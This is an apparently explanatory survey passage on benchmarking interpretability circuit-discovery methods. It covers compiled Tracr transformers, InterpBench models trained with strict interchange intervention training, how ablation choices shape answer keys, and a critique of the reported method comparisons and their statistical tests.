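Two programs make a small test set, and one reason there aren't more is that RASP is awkward to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, published 121 programs and their compiled transformers. They asked GPT-4 to write each program from a description, which worked for 49 of them, and wrote the rest by hand. A program counted as correct only if both it and its compiled transformer matched an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs.

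Thurnherr and Scheurer also tested how well language models of the time could write RASP. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 101 of the tasks, and it solved 57, mostly the easy ones. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. They expected later models to do better.

Most of the programs have three to ten RASP functions, but the longest has 43. The largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters. The paper does not score any circuit discovery methods on the compiled models. Tan and colleagues later used 30 of the programs as blueprints for trained models and kept the eight that passed their checks. All the results below on compiled models come from tracr-xproportion and tracr-reverse.

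### The first scores

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, SP and HISP on both models in 2023. For each list, the corrupted input was another list from the same dataset. They then repeated the tests with zero ablation. They scored both edges and nodes, because SP and HISP select nodes.

| Method | Ablation | xproportion, edges | reverse, edges | xproportion, nodes | reverse, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
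| ACDC | corrupted input | 0.679 | 0.200 | 0.750 | 0.312 |
| SP | corrupted input | 0.525 | 0.193 | 0.818 | 0.375 |
| HISP | corrupted input | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.909 | 0.750 |
| ACDC | zero | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SP | zero | 0.829 | 0.801 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| HISP | zero | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.909 | 0.750 |

With corrupted inputs, all three methods do badly on at least one program. With zero ablation, ACDC makes no mistakes, and Conmy and colleagues report that it finds the exact circuit at any threshold above zero. (Presumably they mean any reasonable threshold, since a huge one would remove every edge.)

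SP selects nodes instead of edges. With zero ablation, it ranks the nodes perfectly in both models, but its edge scores are only about 0.8, so the loss must come from converting nodes to edges. In tracr-xproportion, for example, the conversion adds a direct edge from the input to the output, which the program never uses. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns of a related problem in faithfulness tests, where keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected components can make a circuit look better than it is, because the components may use connections that the method never identified.

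HISP's scores in the table are identical to three decimals under both ablations, although its formula changes when zero replaces the corrupted value. Most of its scores on language models also match across the two ablations. The switch may have had no effect in the code, so the HISP rows for zero ablation deserve some caution. Conmy and colleagues also write in the main text that ACDC beats both other methods on tracr-reverse, but their table puts ACDC at 0.200 and HISP at 0.577.

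### How a method can score below 0.5

An AUROC of 0.200 for ACDC does not necessarily mean that it did worse than guessing, because ACDC returns a set of edges at each threshold and Conmy and colleagues joined the resulting points on the ROC curve pessimistically. For a method that ranks every edge, the same score would mean that planted edges usually ranked below the others, and reversing the ranking would give a score of 0.800.

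Suppose a method returns the same three edges of tracr-reverse at every threshold, and all three are among the 15 planted edges. Its true positive rate is 0.2 and its false positive rate is 0. The only other point on the curve is the trivial one, where the method returns the whole graph and both rates are 1. A straight line between the two points would give an area under the curve of 0.6. The pessimistic curve instead stays at 0.2 until the false positive rate reaches 1, then jumps to 1, so the area is 0.2.

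A method can therefore include no incorrect edges and still score far below 0.5. Choosing whether to include each edge by a single coin toss would give a point near (0.5, 0.5) and a pessimistic area of about 0.25, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean chance performance here, as it usually would.

ACDC is also hard to compare with HISP because it often yields fewer distinct points on the curve. HISP ranks all the nodes, so it yields a new point each time the user keeps one more node. ACDC often returns the same circuit at many thresholds, particularly in a compiled model, where an edge tends to matter a lot or not at all. The pessimistic curve penalises the resulting gaps between points, so part of HISP's lead on tracr-reverse may come from having more points.

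### The edge that resampling cannot see

Miller and colleagues looked for the cause of the low scores in the program itself. The edge from the input to the second head of tracr-xproportion carries only the position of each token. These positions are the same in every list, so replacing them with the positions from another list changes nothing.

We can check this on the example. Take "x a c x" as the original input and "c c a x" as the corrupted one, and ablate one planted edge at a time:

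| Ablated edge | Output with zero ablation | Output with resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Input → first MLP | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 |
| First MLP → second head | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 |
| Input → second head | 2/5, 2/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Second head → Output | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 |

Zeroing the edge from the input to the second head leaves the head with no basis for choosing positions. Its attention spreads evenly over all five tokens, including the special start token and two "x" tokens, and the output is wrong everywhere. Resampling the same edge does not change the output. ACDC would be right to remove the edge, given the test it applies, but the edge is in Conmy and colleagues' answer key, so removing it counts as an error.

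The problem should be worse for tracr-reverse. If the original and corrupted lists have the same length, the model computes the same length and target positions for both. Resampling can then detect only the few edges that carry the tokens to the last head and from there to the output. This would fit ACDC's score of 0.200, which three correct edges out of 15 would give, though other combinations of hits and errors could too.

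Miller and colleagues therefore drew up a new answer key, which contains only the edges that matter under resample ablation. They also changed SP and HISP to score edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

Conmy and colleagues write that they randomised the positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position, in the corrupted inputs. Without this, they recovered none of the components that depend only on position. With randomised positions, resampling the input to the second head would make it attend to the wrong positions, and ACDC should detect the change. It is unclear why ACDC still scored 0.679 and 0.200.

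The randomisation may have been used only in a separate experiment, in which Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a much finer graph of individual neurons and residual stream dimensions and recovered both programs without any superfluous nodes. They used different software for this, at least for tracr-xproportion, and note that their main code could not yet reproduce the result. If the runs behind the table used ordinary positions, Miller and colleagues' explanation accounts for the low scores. Otherwise, something else must also have gone wrong.

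### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues concluded from this case that prompts alone do not determine the correct circuit. In their view, the ablation determines which parts of the computation count as the task. The answer key for zero ablation is correct if working out the positions is part of the task, and the key for resample ablation is correct if the positions are given. Similarly, under zero ablation, a language model's circuit for the IOI task covers everything the model needs to answer, including the parts that determine that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit covers only how the model picks the right name.

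Their evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. They list six choices researchers must make when testing a circuit, such as whether to ablate nodes or edges, which replacement values to use, and whether to treat token positions separately. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices. For the IOI circuit, ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores, and resampled replacement values gave lower scores than averaged ones. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave higher scores than averaging first. Across prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

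A third example comes from a circuit in Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the entire model, its accuracy was about 33%, the same as random guessing. When they resampled its activations from prompts about athletes in other sports, accuracy fell to 0%, because those prompts pushed the model towards a wrong sport. The circuit's accuracy under resampling was also 0%.

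By this argument, a recovery score is meaningful only if the answer key and the search use the same ablation. Once the ablation is fixed, a compiled model has a definite correct circuit, so a method can still get it wrong.

Bhaskar and colleagues met this condition when they tested Edge Pruning on the same two programs. They used resample ablation for language models but, following Conmy and colleagues, zero ablation for the Tracr models. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly, and each run took less than five minutes on one GPU.

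That result is weaker evidence than ACDC's perfect score. ACDC found the circuit across a range of thresholds, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues tuned Edge Pruning separately for each program. They changed the number of training steps, the sparsity target and the learning rate for the masks, which was 1 for tracr-xproportion and 0.03 for tracr-reverse. We can't infer from two successes with different settings how often the method would find a circuit that nobody knew beforehand.

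### Was it the method or the test?

ACDC's failures are mostly the fault of the test, since the algorithm fails only when the ablation and the answer key don't match. It got a perfect score when Conmy and colleagues changed the ablation to match the answer key, and also when Miller and colleagues instead changed the answer key.

Miller and colleagues removed the positional edge from the ground-truth circuit for tracr-xproportion because the program shows that the edge's relevant content never changes. Anyone can verify this without running ACDC, so it seems unfair to object that, in this case, they simply adjusted the answers until the methods passed.

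A better objection is that the corrected test is too easy. Under resample ablation, the correct circuit consists of the edges whose replacement changes the output. ACDC replaces each edge and checks whether the output changes, so it is bound to find those edges as long as no two can substitute for each other. A perfect score then confirms that the software works, but is little evidence of how ACDC performs on harder cases.

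The low scores of SP and HISP are partly due to the methods themselves. SP selects nodes, so it reaches only about 0.8 on edges even when the ablation matches the answer key. The edge versions of both methods remove this problem.

Zero ablation did worse than corrupted inputs on two other tasks, so it is not the better choice in general. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC's AUROC against the hand-traced circuit was 0.869 with corrupted inputs and 0.539 with zeros. On a task in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function, zero ablation gave a circuit of 177 edges with a KL divergence of 3.35, while corrupted inputs at the same threshold gave 98 edges and a divergence of 0.67.

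Zero ablation probably works so well on compiled models because zero has a clear meaning there. If `is_x` is 0, the token is not an "x". Layers with nothing to compute write zeros, so zeroing their output changes nothing. In a trained model, zeroing can also remove constants that later components depend on, such as the 5 that H1 writes in the toy model.

### Why compiled models are an unusual target

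In a compiled model, each variable has its own dimensions of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, and each component reads only the variables that the program specifies. For most pairs of components, the product of weight matrices that determines how much one picks up from the other is therefore zero. One could find much of the circuit by multiplying these matrices, without running the model. Because most edges outside the circuit have no effect, even a crude method can separate them from the edges inside it.

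Unlike models compiled by Tracr, trained models often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is known as superposition. The features then overlap, so a component that reads one also picks up a little of the others. An edge outside the circuit might therefore have a small effect, and whether a method includes it depends on the threshold the user sets.

Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream in most language models. Attention heads in its models either select a position or ignore it, while trained heads can give positions different weights. RASP programs produce a definite output, whereas circuits in language models often only make some words slightly more or less likely.

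Lindner and colleagues therefore advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, but that success on compiled transformers doesn't guarantee success on trained ones. They consider compiled models suitable for testing methods but not for developing them.

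Success on compiled models may not even be the right minimum requirement, because some methods might rely on features that only real models have, as Lindner and colleagues acknowledge. ACDC is close to an example. When it replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs, it did well on the IOI task and failed on tracr-reverse. When it replaced them with zeros, the results were the opposite. A researcher who chose an ablation using the original compiled tests would have picked the worse one for GPT-2 Small.

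Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic, while still knowing the circuit, by compressing them into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that projects the residual stream into a smaller space, penalizing differences from the original model's output at each layer. For the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, 6 dimensions were enough to replace the original 14. The compressed model dropped information it didn't need, such as whether a token was an "a" or a "c", and stored some of the remaining information in overlapping directions, as trained models do.

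Compression worked less well on a program that sorts numbers. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original compiled model, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The original had a separate dimension for each possible target position, whereas the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number. The same components may still have been passing the same information to each other, but knowing the program was no longer enough to be sure of that.

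## How is a transformer trained to contain a known circuit, and does it work?

Lindner and colleagues' compression starts with compiled weights and makes them more like trained ones. The alternative is to start with random weights and train by gradient descent as usual, with extra loss terms that force the computation into chosen components. Gupta and colleagues trained the InterpBench models this way. The circuits planted in these models do well on tests that disturb one component at a time, and less well on harsher tests.

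### Interchange intervention training

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training (IIT) in 2022. It uses a high-level model, which performs the task in known steps, and a low-level model, which is the transformer that will learn the task. Before training, the researcher decides which component of the transformer should carry out each step.

In the toy model for indirect object identification, the high-level model has two steps: find out whether the first or the second name repeats, then give the other name. We align the first step with head H1 and the second with head H3. Now take two inputs, a base and a source, and run the high-level model on the base while replacing the result of its first step with the result from the source:

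| Run of the high-level model | Names | Which name repeats | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" | Mary, John | second | Mary |
| Source: "Alice and Bob … Alice gave a drink to" | Alice, Bob | first | Bob |
| Base, with the first step taken from the source | Mary, John | first | John |

The third answer differs from both ordinary answers. IIT makes the same replacement in the transformer. It runs the model on the base, replaces H1's output with its output on the source, and penalises any answer other than "John". To avoid the penalty, H1's output has to encode which position repeats. If it encoded "Alice" instead, it would not determine whether H3 should copy "Mary" or "John".

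As Gupta and colleagues restate it, the IIT loss is

L_IIT = Σ Loss(IntInv(M_H, b, s, V), IntInv(M_L, b, s, Π(V))),

where the sum runs over pairs of a base b and a source s. M_H and M_L are the high-level and the low-level model, V is a step of the high-level model, and Π(V) is the set of transformer components aligned with it. IntInv(M, b, s, V) is the output of M on b when V has the value it would have on s. This is the resample ablation from earlier sections, now part of the training. "Loss" is the cross-entropy for tasks with discrete answers and the squared error for tasks with numerical ones.

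### What IIT leaves unchecked

IIT replaces only components that belong to the planted circuit, so it does not constrain the others. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a three-node model that should compute 3x + 2, where only one node belongs to the circuit.

Suppose that the circuit node A writes 3x + 2, the outside nodes B and C write x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three. Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 4:

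| Node taken from the source | A | B | C | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 1 | −4 | 2 | 5 |
| B and C | 5 | 4 | −4 | 5 | 5 |

IIT makes only the first replacement, of A. The model passes that test and answers every ordinary input correctly. But B and C both affect the output, so a discovery method that returned them would be scored as wrong against the answer key even though it was right about this model.

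Gupta and colleagues trained models with IIT alone and then resampled each node. They found that resampling nodes outside the planted circuit often changed the output.

### Three losses instead of one

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) closes the gap by replacing outside nodes too. It combines three losses:

- The IIT loss, as above.
- The strictness loss, Loss(y_b, IntInv(M_L, b, s, W)), where W is a node outside the circuit and y_b is the correct output for the base. Replacing W should change nothing. In the example, replacing B gives 8 instead of 5, so the squared error is 9.
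- The behaviour loss, Loss(y_b, M_L(b)), which is the ordinary training loss without any replacement.

Gupta and colleagues gave the first and third losses a weight of 1 and the strictness loss a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. In a trial on four tasks, 0.5 worked best. Lower weights let nodes outside the circuit interfere, and higher ones made the circuit nodes follow the high-level model less closely. Results also varied with the random seed. Across ten seeds on seven tasks, the standard deviations of the scores averaged 7 to 9 percentage points, though scores on some tasks barely varied.

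The strictness loss still permits a node outside the circuit to contribute a constant, like the 5 that H1 writes in the toy model. Such a node matters only under zero ablation.

### Replacing many outside nodes at once

The original form of SIIT replaces one outside node per training step. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suspected that this allows backup behaviour, in which one component takes over when another fails. While one outside node is replaced, the others still work and can compensate for it.

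To see how a model could exploit this, suppose the planted circuit adds two numbers. One circuit head carries the first number, another carries the second, and an MLP adds them. Two heads outside the circuit each carry both numbers. The MLP ignores these two heads unless they carry the same pair of numbers and each number differs from the one in the corresponding circuit head. In that case, it adds the pair from the outside heads instead.

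Replacing any one head's output gives the correct result. If a circuit head's output changes, the outside heads' outputs conflict only with that one, so the MLP does not use them. If one outside head's output changes, the two outside heads no longer match, so the MLP again does not use them. But if both outside heads' outputs come from another input, the model's output can change completely. Such a model contains a second copy of the calculation that does not show up in any of the three losses. Nothing rewards a model for this particular arrangement, and Anders and Garriga-Alonso offer the idea as speculation, but the original losses do not rule it out.

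To fix this, they toss a coin for each outside node at every step and replace all the selected nodes together. Replacing every outside node at each step would not work, because B and C in the 3x + 2 example would change together and their changes would cancel out. With coin tosses, exactly one of the two changes in about half of the steps.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed how training uses the three losses. The original algorithm updates the weights three times per batch, once for each loss, so it keeps switching between objectives. A single update on the sum of the losses had worked worse, but they got it to work by lowering β₂, a setting of the optimisation algorithm Adam, from 0.999 to 0.9, so that the influence of past gradients fades faster.

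Gupta and colleagues used both changes for the models they later added to InterpBench. The 16 models in their main evaluation come from the original version, which used one outside node at a time.

### The InterpBench models

InterpBench contains 86 models. By Gupta and colleagues' count, 85 follow RASP programs, of which GPT-4 wrote 26 and 59 come from TracrBench. The other model performs the IOI task. The researchers used 16 of the program-based models to compare discovery methods and added the other 69 afterwards.

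For each program, the compiled Tracr model serves as the high-level model. The transformer to be trained has the same layers but up to four attention heads in each, where the compiled one usually has one or two. The extra heads provide components that should stay outside the circuit. The assignment follows simple rules:

- Each layer corresponds to the same layer of the compiled model.
- Each head that the program uses corresponds to a randomly chosen head in that layer.
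- Each MLP that the program uses corresponds to the MLP in that layer.

The 16 main tasks include computing the fraction of tokens so far that are "x" (case 3, the same task as tracr-xproportion), removing consecutive duplicates (case 19) and detecting spam keywords (case 20). Fourteen have discrete answers and two have numerical ones. Training used 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs per task and usually took one to eight hours on one GPU.

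Training of the main models continued until they scored 100% on two measures on held-out validation inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the transformer and the high-level model agree after a replacement inside the circuit. Strict interchange intervention accuracy is the share in which the transformer's answer stays the same after a replacement outside the circuit. The 69 later models score at least 99.9% on the first measure and at least 99.6% on the second.

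### Do the outside nodes stay out of the computation?

Gupta and colleagues checked the main models by ablating each node separately and counting how often the output became wrong. For the two numerical tasks, they counted an output as wrong if it changed by 0.05 or more.

Under resample ablation, the output appears to depend almost entirely on the planted circuits. In 11 of the 16 models, replacing any circuit node changed the output practically every time. Replacing a node outside the circuit changed it at most 9% of the time in case 3, 4% in case 21, and 1% in the other models. The models were trained to behave this way, so the result mainly confirms that the training generalises to new inputs. Outside nodes had just as little influence under mean ablation, which was not used in training.

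InterpBench's answer keys may have faults, but they are far better than the hand-traced IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. The paper ran the resampling test on that circuit for comparison. Resampling a node in the circuit changed the model's answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a node outside it. Some nodes outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. For example, resampling the first layer's MLP, which the circuit leaves out, changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

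One main model has a different fault, even under resampling. In case 8, which returns its input, at least one node in the planted circuit has practically no effect. A method that relies on resampling would be right to leave that node out, but would score lower for doing so.

Zero ablation separates the circuit from the other nodes much less cleanly. In half of the models, zeroing at least one node outside the circuit affects the output. The most extreme example is case 4, which compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Zeroing its median outside node changes the output 75% of the time, and zeroing one of them changes it every time, which is more often than for any node in the circuit. In case 20, zeroing a circuit node never changes the output, but zeroing one particular outside node changes it 10% of the time.

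Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable anyway. Constant outputs from nodes outside the circuit plausibly explain much of the effect, since SIIT permits them. In support, they report that most of the outside nodes in question have small outputs that vary little. Their example is a head in case 3 whose output has an average size of 1.51 and a standard deviation of 0.55. They say they do not understand an MLP in case 11, but its normalised figures are 1.33 and 0.55, so it is hard to see why the head should be more reassuring than the MLP.

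### Ablating everything outside the circuit

If the planted circuit does all the work, the model should still perform its task when every outside node is ablated at once. The results vary enormously:

| Case | Task | One outside node resampled: largest effect | One outside node zeroed: largest effect | All outside nodes averaged: accuracy | All outside nodes zeroed: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
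| 3 | fraction of "x" tokens | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 4 | opening minus closing brackets | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 26 | repeat tokens incrementally | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 29 | abbreviate each token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 37 | reverse each word, with exceptions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 36 | classify tokens by emoji | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cases 3 and 4, the two numerical tasks, have the worst results under mean ablation. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the strict tolerance of 0.05. In case 3, 28.9% of the outputs stay within 0.1 of the original, 84.1% within 0.25 and 98.9% within 0.5. The correct answers in this task are fractions between 0 and 1, so even a model that always answered 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5. The strict tolerance may explain why the accuracy is exactly zero, but most outputs are off by more than 0.1, which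 is a large error for a fraction.

Tolerance can't explain the other cases, where the answers are discrete. In case 29, no node outside the circuit has a measurable effect by itself under any type of ablation, but mean-ablating all of them together makes a quarter of the answers wrong.

Constants don't explain it either, because mean ablation leaves them unchanged. So in the 14 models that lose accuracy, at least some outside nodes must write different things on different inputs. (An exception is possible if the averages also ran over token positions, because a node could then write a fixed value for each position and still be disturbed.)

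This has two possible explanations. The outside nodes may help with the task but compensate for each other, so that ablating any one of them doesn't reveal its contribution. The original training would not have prevented that. Gupta and colleagues reply that averaging many nodes at once creates combinations of activations that never occur when the model runs normally, and that these can disrupt even a circuit that needs none of the nodes. They expect ordinary models to have the same problem.

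Resampling all the outside nodes from a single other input would help decide between the two, because the replacement values would at least be consistent with one another. Gupta and colleagues report the joint test only for averages and zeros. The revised training includes joint resampling, and the later models score at least 99.6% on strict accuracy. This makes hidden backups less likely in those models, but it is not evidence about the 16 models in the main evaluation.

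### The training checks nodes, but the answer key lists edges

SIIT replaces the outputs of whole components, but discovery methods are scored on edges. The difference hardly matters for an edge that starts or ends at a node outside the circuit, because the whole node is supposed to be irrelevant. However, an edge between two circuit nodes can carry a signal even when it isn't in the planted circuit.

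In the toy model, H1 should influence the output only through H3. Suppose that H1 also writes to the output directly, and that the lead of "Mary" over "John" is

lead = 3 × (signal from H3) + 1 × (signal from H1),

where each signal is +1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John". Normally the lead is 4. Replacing H1 also flips H3, which gives −4. Replacing only H3 gives −3 + 1 = −2. The model answers "John" in both cases, exactly as the high-level model does, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. But the edge H1 → Output supplies a quarter of the lead, and ablating it lowers the lead from 4 to 2. A method that returned this edge would be describing the model correctly, and the answer key would count it as an error. How often this occurs in InterpBench is unknown. The cross-entropy loss puts some pressure on such edges, because a lead of −2 is less decisive than −4, but an accuracy of 100%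 does not exclude them.

A similar problem arises inside the attention heads. The discovery methods treat a head's query, key and value inputs separately, but SIIT doesn't constrain how a head uses them. A signal that enters through the value in the compiled model might enter through the query in the trained one. Gupta and colleagues therefore merge the three inputs before scoring, both in the answer key and in the discovered circuit, so a method gets credit for a connection to a head if it finds any of the three. This is fairer because training never enforced the distinction, but InterpBench cannot show whether a method found the right input.

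The labels of the IOI model are coarser still. It has six layers with four heads each, and follows a simplified version of the hand-traced circuit in three steps:

1. A duplicate token head finds the position where a repeated name first occurred.
2. An S-inhibition head passes on which name to suppress.
3. A name mover head raises the scores of all the other names.

Each step corresponds to an entire layer of the trained model. Resampling the nodes outside the circuit has little effect, at most 0.1%. But training on whole layers does not determine how the heads within a layer divide the computation. If one head did all of a layer's computation, a method that returned only that head would be right about the mechanism but would still miss part of the planted circuit.

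### How often does the training succeed?

The published models are the successful ones. In 2026, Tan and colleagues applied the same training procedure to 30 more TracrBench programs, which gives an idea of the failure rate. They saved and reloaded each trained transformer, then checked whether it reproduced the program's behaviour on inputs it had not seen in training. Twenty-one failed, one program took too long to compile, and eight passed.

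This check tests only behaviour, so the 21 models that failed it did not reliably reproduce their programs' outputs, which is a more basic failure than having a circuit in the wrong place. By contrast, the 59 TracrBench models in InterpBench all have an accuracy of at least 99.96%. The two results may be compatible. TracrBench has 121 programs, and Tan and colleagues were looking for additional ones, so they may have been left with those that are hard to train. Either way, SIIT can't yet reliably plant every circuit, and the available test models probably over-represent circuits that gradient descent learns easily.

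The models are also less varied than their number suggests. Tan and colleagues count 84 program-based models and two versions of the IOI model. They found that one of the 84 was defective as released and that 48 others had the same circuits as eight models they kept, which leaves 35 program-based models. Circuits repeat because different tasks can require the same kind of operation. For example, separate models compute the square, cube, sine and cosine of each number, but each function needs only an operation on single positions, which an MLP can perform.

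Anders and Garriga-Alonso write that even in InterpBench's first release, which had 17 models, some tasks do not work as intended and others are pure memorisation. They don't say which, but checking whether a token has an odd or even number of letters is a likely example of memorisation, since the model can store one answer per token. They considered cases 3, 4, 18, 19 and 21 the most robust, but these include the two models that did worst when all their outside nodes were averaged.

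### Several circuits in one model

Each InterpBench model performs a single task, whereas a language model performs a great many with the same components. Anders and Garriga-Alonso used SIIT to train models that contain several known circuits at once. They designed four tasks by hand:

- decide whether the brackets in a string balance
- decide whether a string has more opening than closing brackets
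- remove consecutive duplicates
- remove every token that has occurred before

In a combined model, the first input token is the task number, and one attention head is assigned to read it. The circuits have separate heads but share MLPs, so the same MLP has to do different things depending on the task.

An intervention can pair inputs from different tasks. If the base is a string of brackets and the source is a string of letters, a replacement can put the letter "c" into the bracket task, for which the high-level model defines no output. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with random valid ones. They could have avoided the problem by pairing only inputs from the same task, but then no replacement would have changed the task number, and the head that reads it would have had no training signal.

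Random strings of brackets almost never balance, so a model can reach about 99% accuracy on them by always answering "unbalanced". With such data, replacements inside the circuit would rarely change the answer, and the IIT loss would provide little training signal. The circuit for this task checks that the running count of opening minus closing brackets never falls below zero and that it ends at zero. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore included many strings that fail only one of these checks, so that replacing the result of a single check often changes the answer.

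Such models would be a harder test of circuit discovery than InterpBench, because an edge into a shared MLP can belong to the circuit for one task and be irrelevant to another. Anders and Garriga-Alonso instead hoped to use them to test sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating mixed neuron responses into interpretable features. They hoped the shared MLPs would contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, but they ran out of time before they could look for such neurons or test any autoencoders.

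They also saw that if an autoencoder failed to find the expected features, it would be hard to tell whether the autoencoder was bad or SIIT had not planted the computation as intended.

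## Which methods recover the circuits in InterpBench?

Two studies have compared the methods on InterpBench. In the 2024 study, ACDC and EAP-IG recovered the planted circuits best, and EAP came last by a wide margin. In the 2026 study, which used a different set of 16 models, ACDC and EAP-IG led again, but EAP came third, ahead of both versions of subnetwork probing. Part of the ranking therefore depends on the choice of models and the scoring method.

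### The 2024 comparison

Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, node SP, edge SP, EAP and EAP-IG on their 16 main models and calculated an edge AUROC for each method on each model. For EAP-IG, they averaged gradients over ten points. Node SP selects nodes, so they again had to convert its selections to edges.

The methods optimised different quantities. ACDC and SP used the KL divergence for tasks with discrete answers and the L2 distance for numerical ones. EAP and EAP-IG used the cross-entropy loss and the mean absolute error. A difference in results between ACDC and EAP, for example, may therefore come partly from the quantities they optimised.

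ACDC had a median AUROC of 0.959 and EAP-IG had 0.910, according to the values that Tan and colleagues later took from the published plot. But every method, including ACDC, scored below 0.861 on about a quarter of the models. The circuits in these trained models were also harder for ACDC to recover than those in their compiled Tracr counterparts. Its edge AUROC was at least as high on the compiled version in all but five cases.

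The table compares each pair of methods statistically, with the method that tended to score higher listed first. The effect size is the probability that a random score from the first method is higher than a random score from the second, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and Gupta and colleagues call anything above 0.71 large.

| Comparison | p-value | Effect size | p-value × 65,536 |
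|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC over EAP-IG | 0.099481 | 0.555 | 6,519.6 |
| ACDC over edge SP | 0.028417 | 0.541 | 1,862.3 |
| ACDC over node SP | 0.000427 | 0.742 | 28.0 |
| ACDC over EAP | 0.000061 | 0.910 | 4.0 |
| EAP-IG over edge SP | 0.307821 | 0.514 | 20,173.4 |
| EAP-IG over node SP | 0.000979 | 0.684 | 64.2 |
| EAP-IG over EAP | 0.000648 | 0.889 | 42.5 |
| Edge SP over node SP | 0.015503 | 0.645 | 1,016.0 |
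| Edge SP over EAP | 0.000031 | 0.887 | 2.0 |
| Node SP over EAP | 0.000153 | 0.844 | 10.0 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is significantly better than every method except EAP-IG, and that edge SP is a close third. The finding that ACDC outperforms node SP was new. Conmy and colleagues' earlier tests, on a handful of tasks, had not shown a clear difference between the two.

### Which test produced these p-values?

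The row for ACDC and edge SP looks wrong at first because it has a p-value of 0.028 even though an effect size of 0.541 means almost no difference. Gupta and colleagues say they used the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney U-test, which treats the two methods' scores as unrelated samples. With 16 scores per method and an effect size of 0.541, that test gives a p-value of about 0.7.

The last column of the table suggests an explanation. Five of the ten p-values are whole multiples of 1/65,536, to the precision given, and 65,536 is 2^16. This is what we would expect from another test by Wilcoxon, the signed-rank test, which is paired. It works like this:

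1. For each of the 16 models, subtract one method's AUROC from the other's.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the models on which the generally weaker method won.
4. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so all 2^16 patterns of signs would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of patterns at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction.

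The smallest possible p-value with 16 models is therefore 2/65,536, or 0.000031, which occurs when one method wins on all of them. This is the p-value for edge SP against EAP. The test can also produce the other four whole numbers, 4, 10, 28 and 1,016, with 16 pairs, but it can't produce most even numbers in that range. The remaining five p-values don't fit the pattern, but statistical software usually switches to an approximation when two methods tie on a model, and ties are likely if both methods sometimes score a perfect 1.

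So the paper almost certainly names the wrong test. Fortunately, the paired test is the better choice here, because all the methods ran on the same models. Suppose one method scores 0.01 higher than another on every model, while scores range from 0.7 to 1 across models. A paired test would detect the difference, but the spread between models would hide it in an unpaired test. This seems to have happened with ACDC and edge SP. ACDC did slightly better on most models, and scores varied far more between models than between the two methods.

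If this reading is right, we can also infer some results that the table doesn't show directly. Edge SP beat EAP on all 16 models. ACDC beat EAP on 15 and lost on one, by the smallest margin of the 16. Node SP beat ACDC on one to three models, including case 33, where ACDC lost to every method except EAP.

Two of Gupta and colleagues' conclusions are still stronger than their results support. The first is that ACDC is significantly better than edge SP. With ten comparisons, a few low p-values can arise by chance, and the usual strict correction (Bonferroni) would require a p-value below 0.005. ACDC's lead over edge SP and edge SP's lead over node SP do not meet that threshold, but the other six significant results do.

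InterpBench also describes EAP-IG as "as good as ACDC" on these tasks because the test found no significant difference. But 16 models are too few to rule out a moderate difference. ACDC's lead over EAP-IG has a slightly larger effect size than its lead over edge SP, which the paper counts as real.

### Many of the planted circuits are tiny

The 16 models are also a narrower test than they might seem, because many of their circuits are small. The first version of the 2026 study, which Tan and colleagues posted on 9 August, used the same models as its test set and found that the median circuit has one edge and the largest has 16.

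Gupta and colleagues' ablation results fit this count. In eight of the models, the smallest and largest effects of mean-ablating a circuit node are identical to two decimals, probably because the circuit contains only one component. The eight tasks include abbreviating each token and reversing each word, both of which a single MLP can do.

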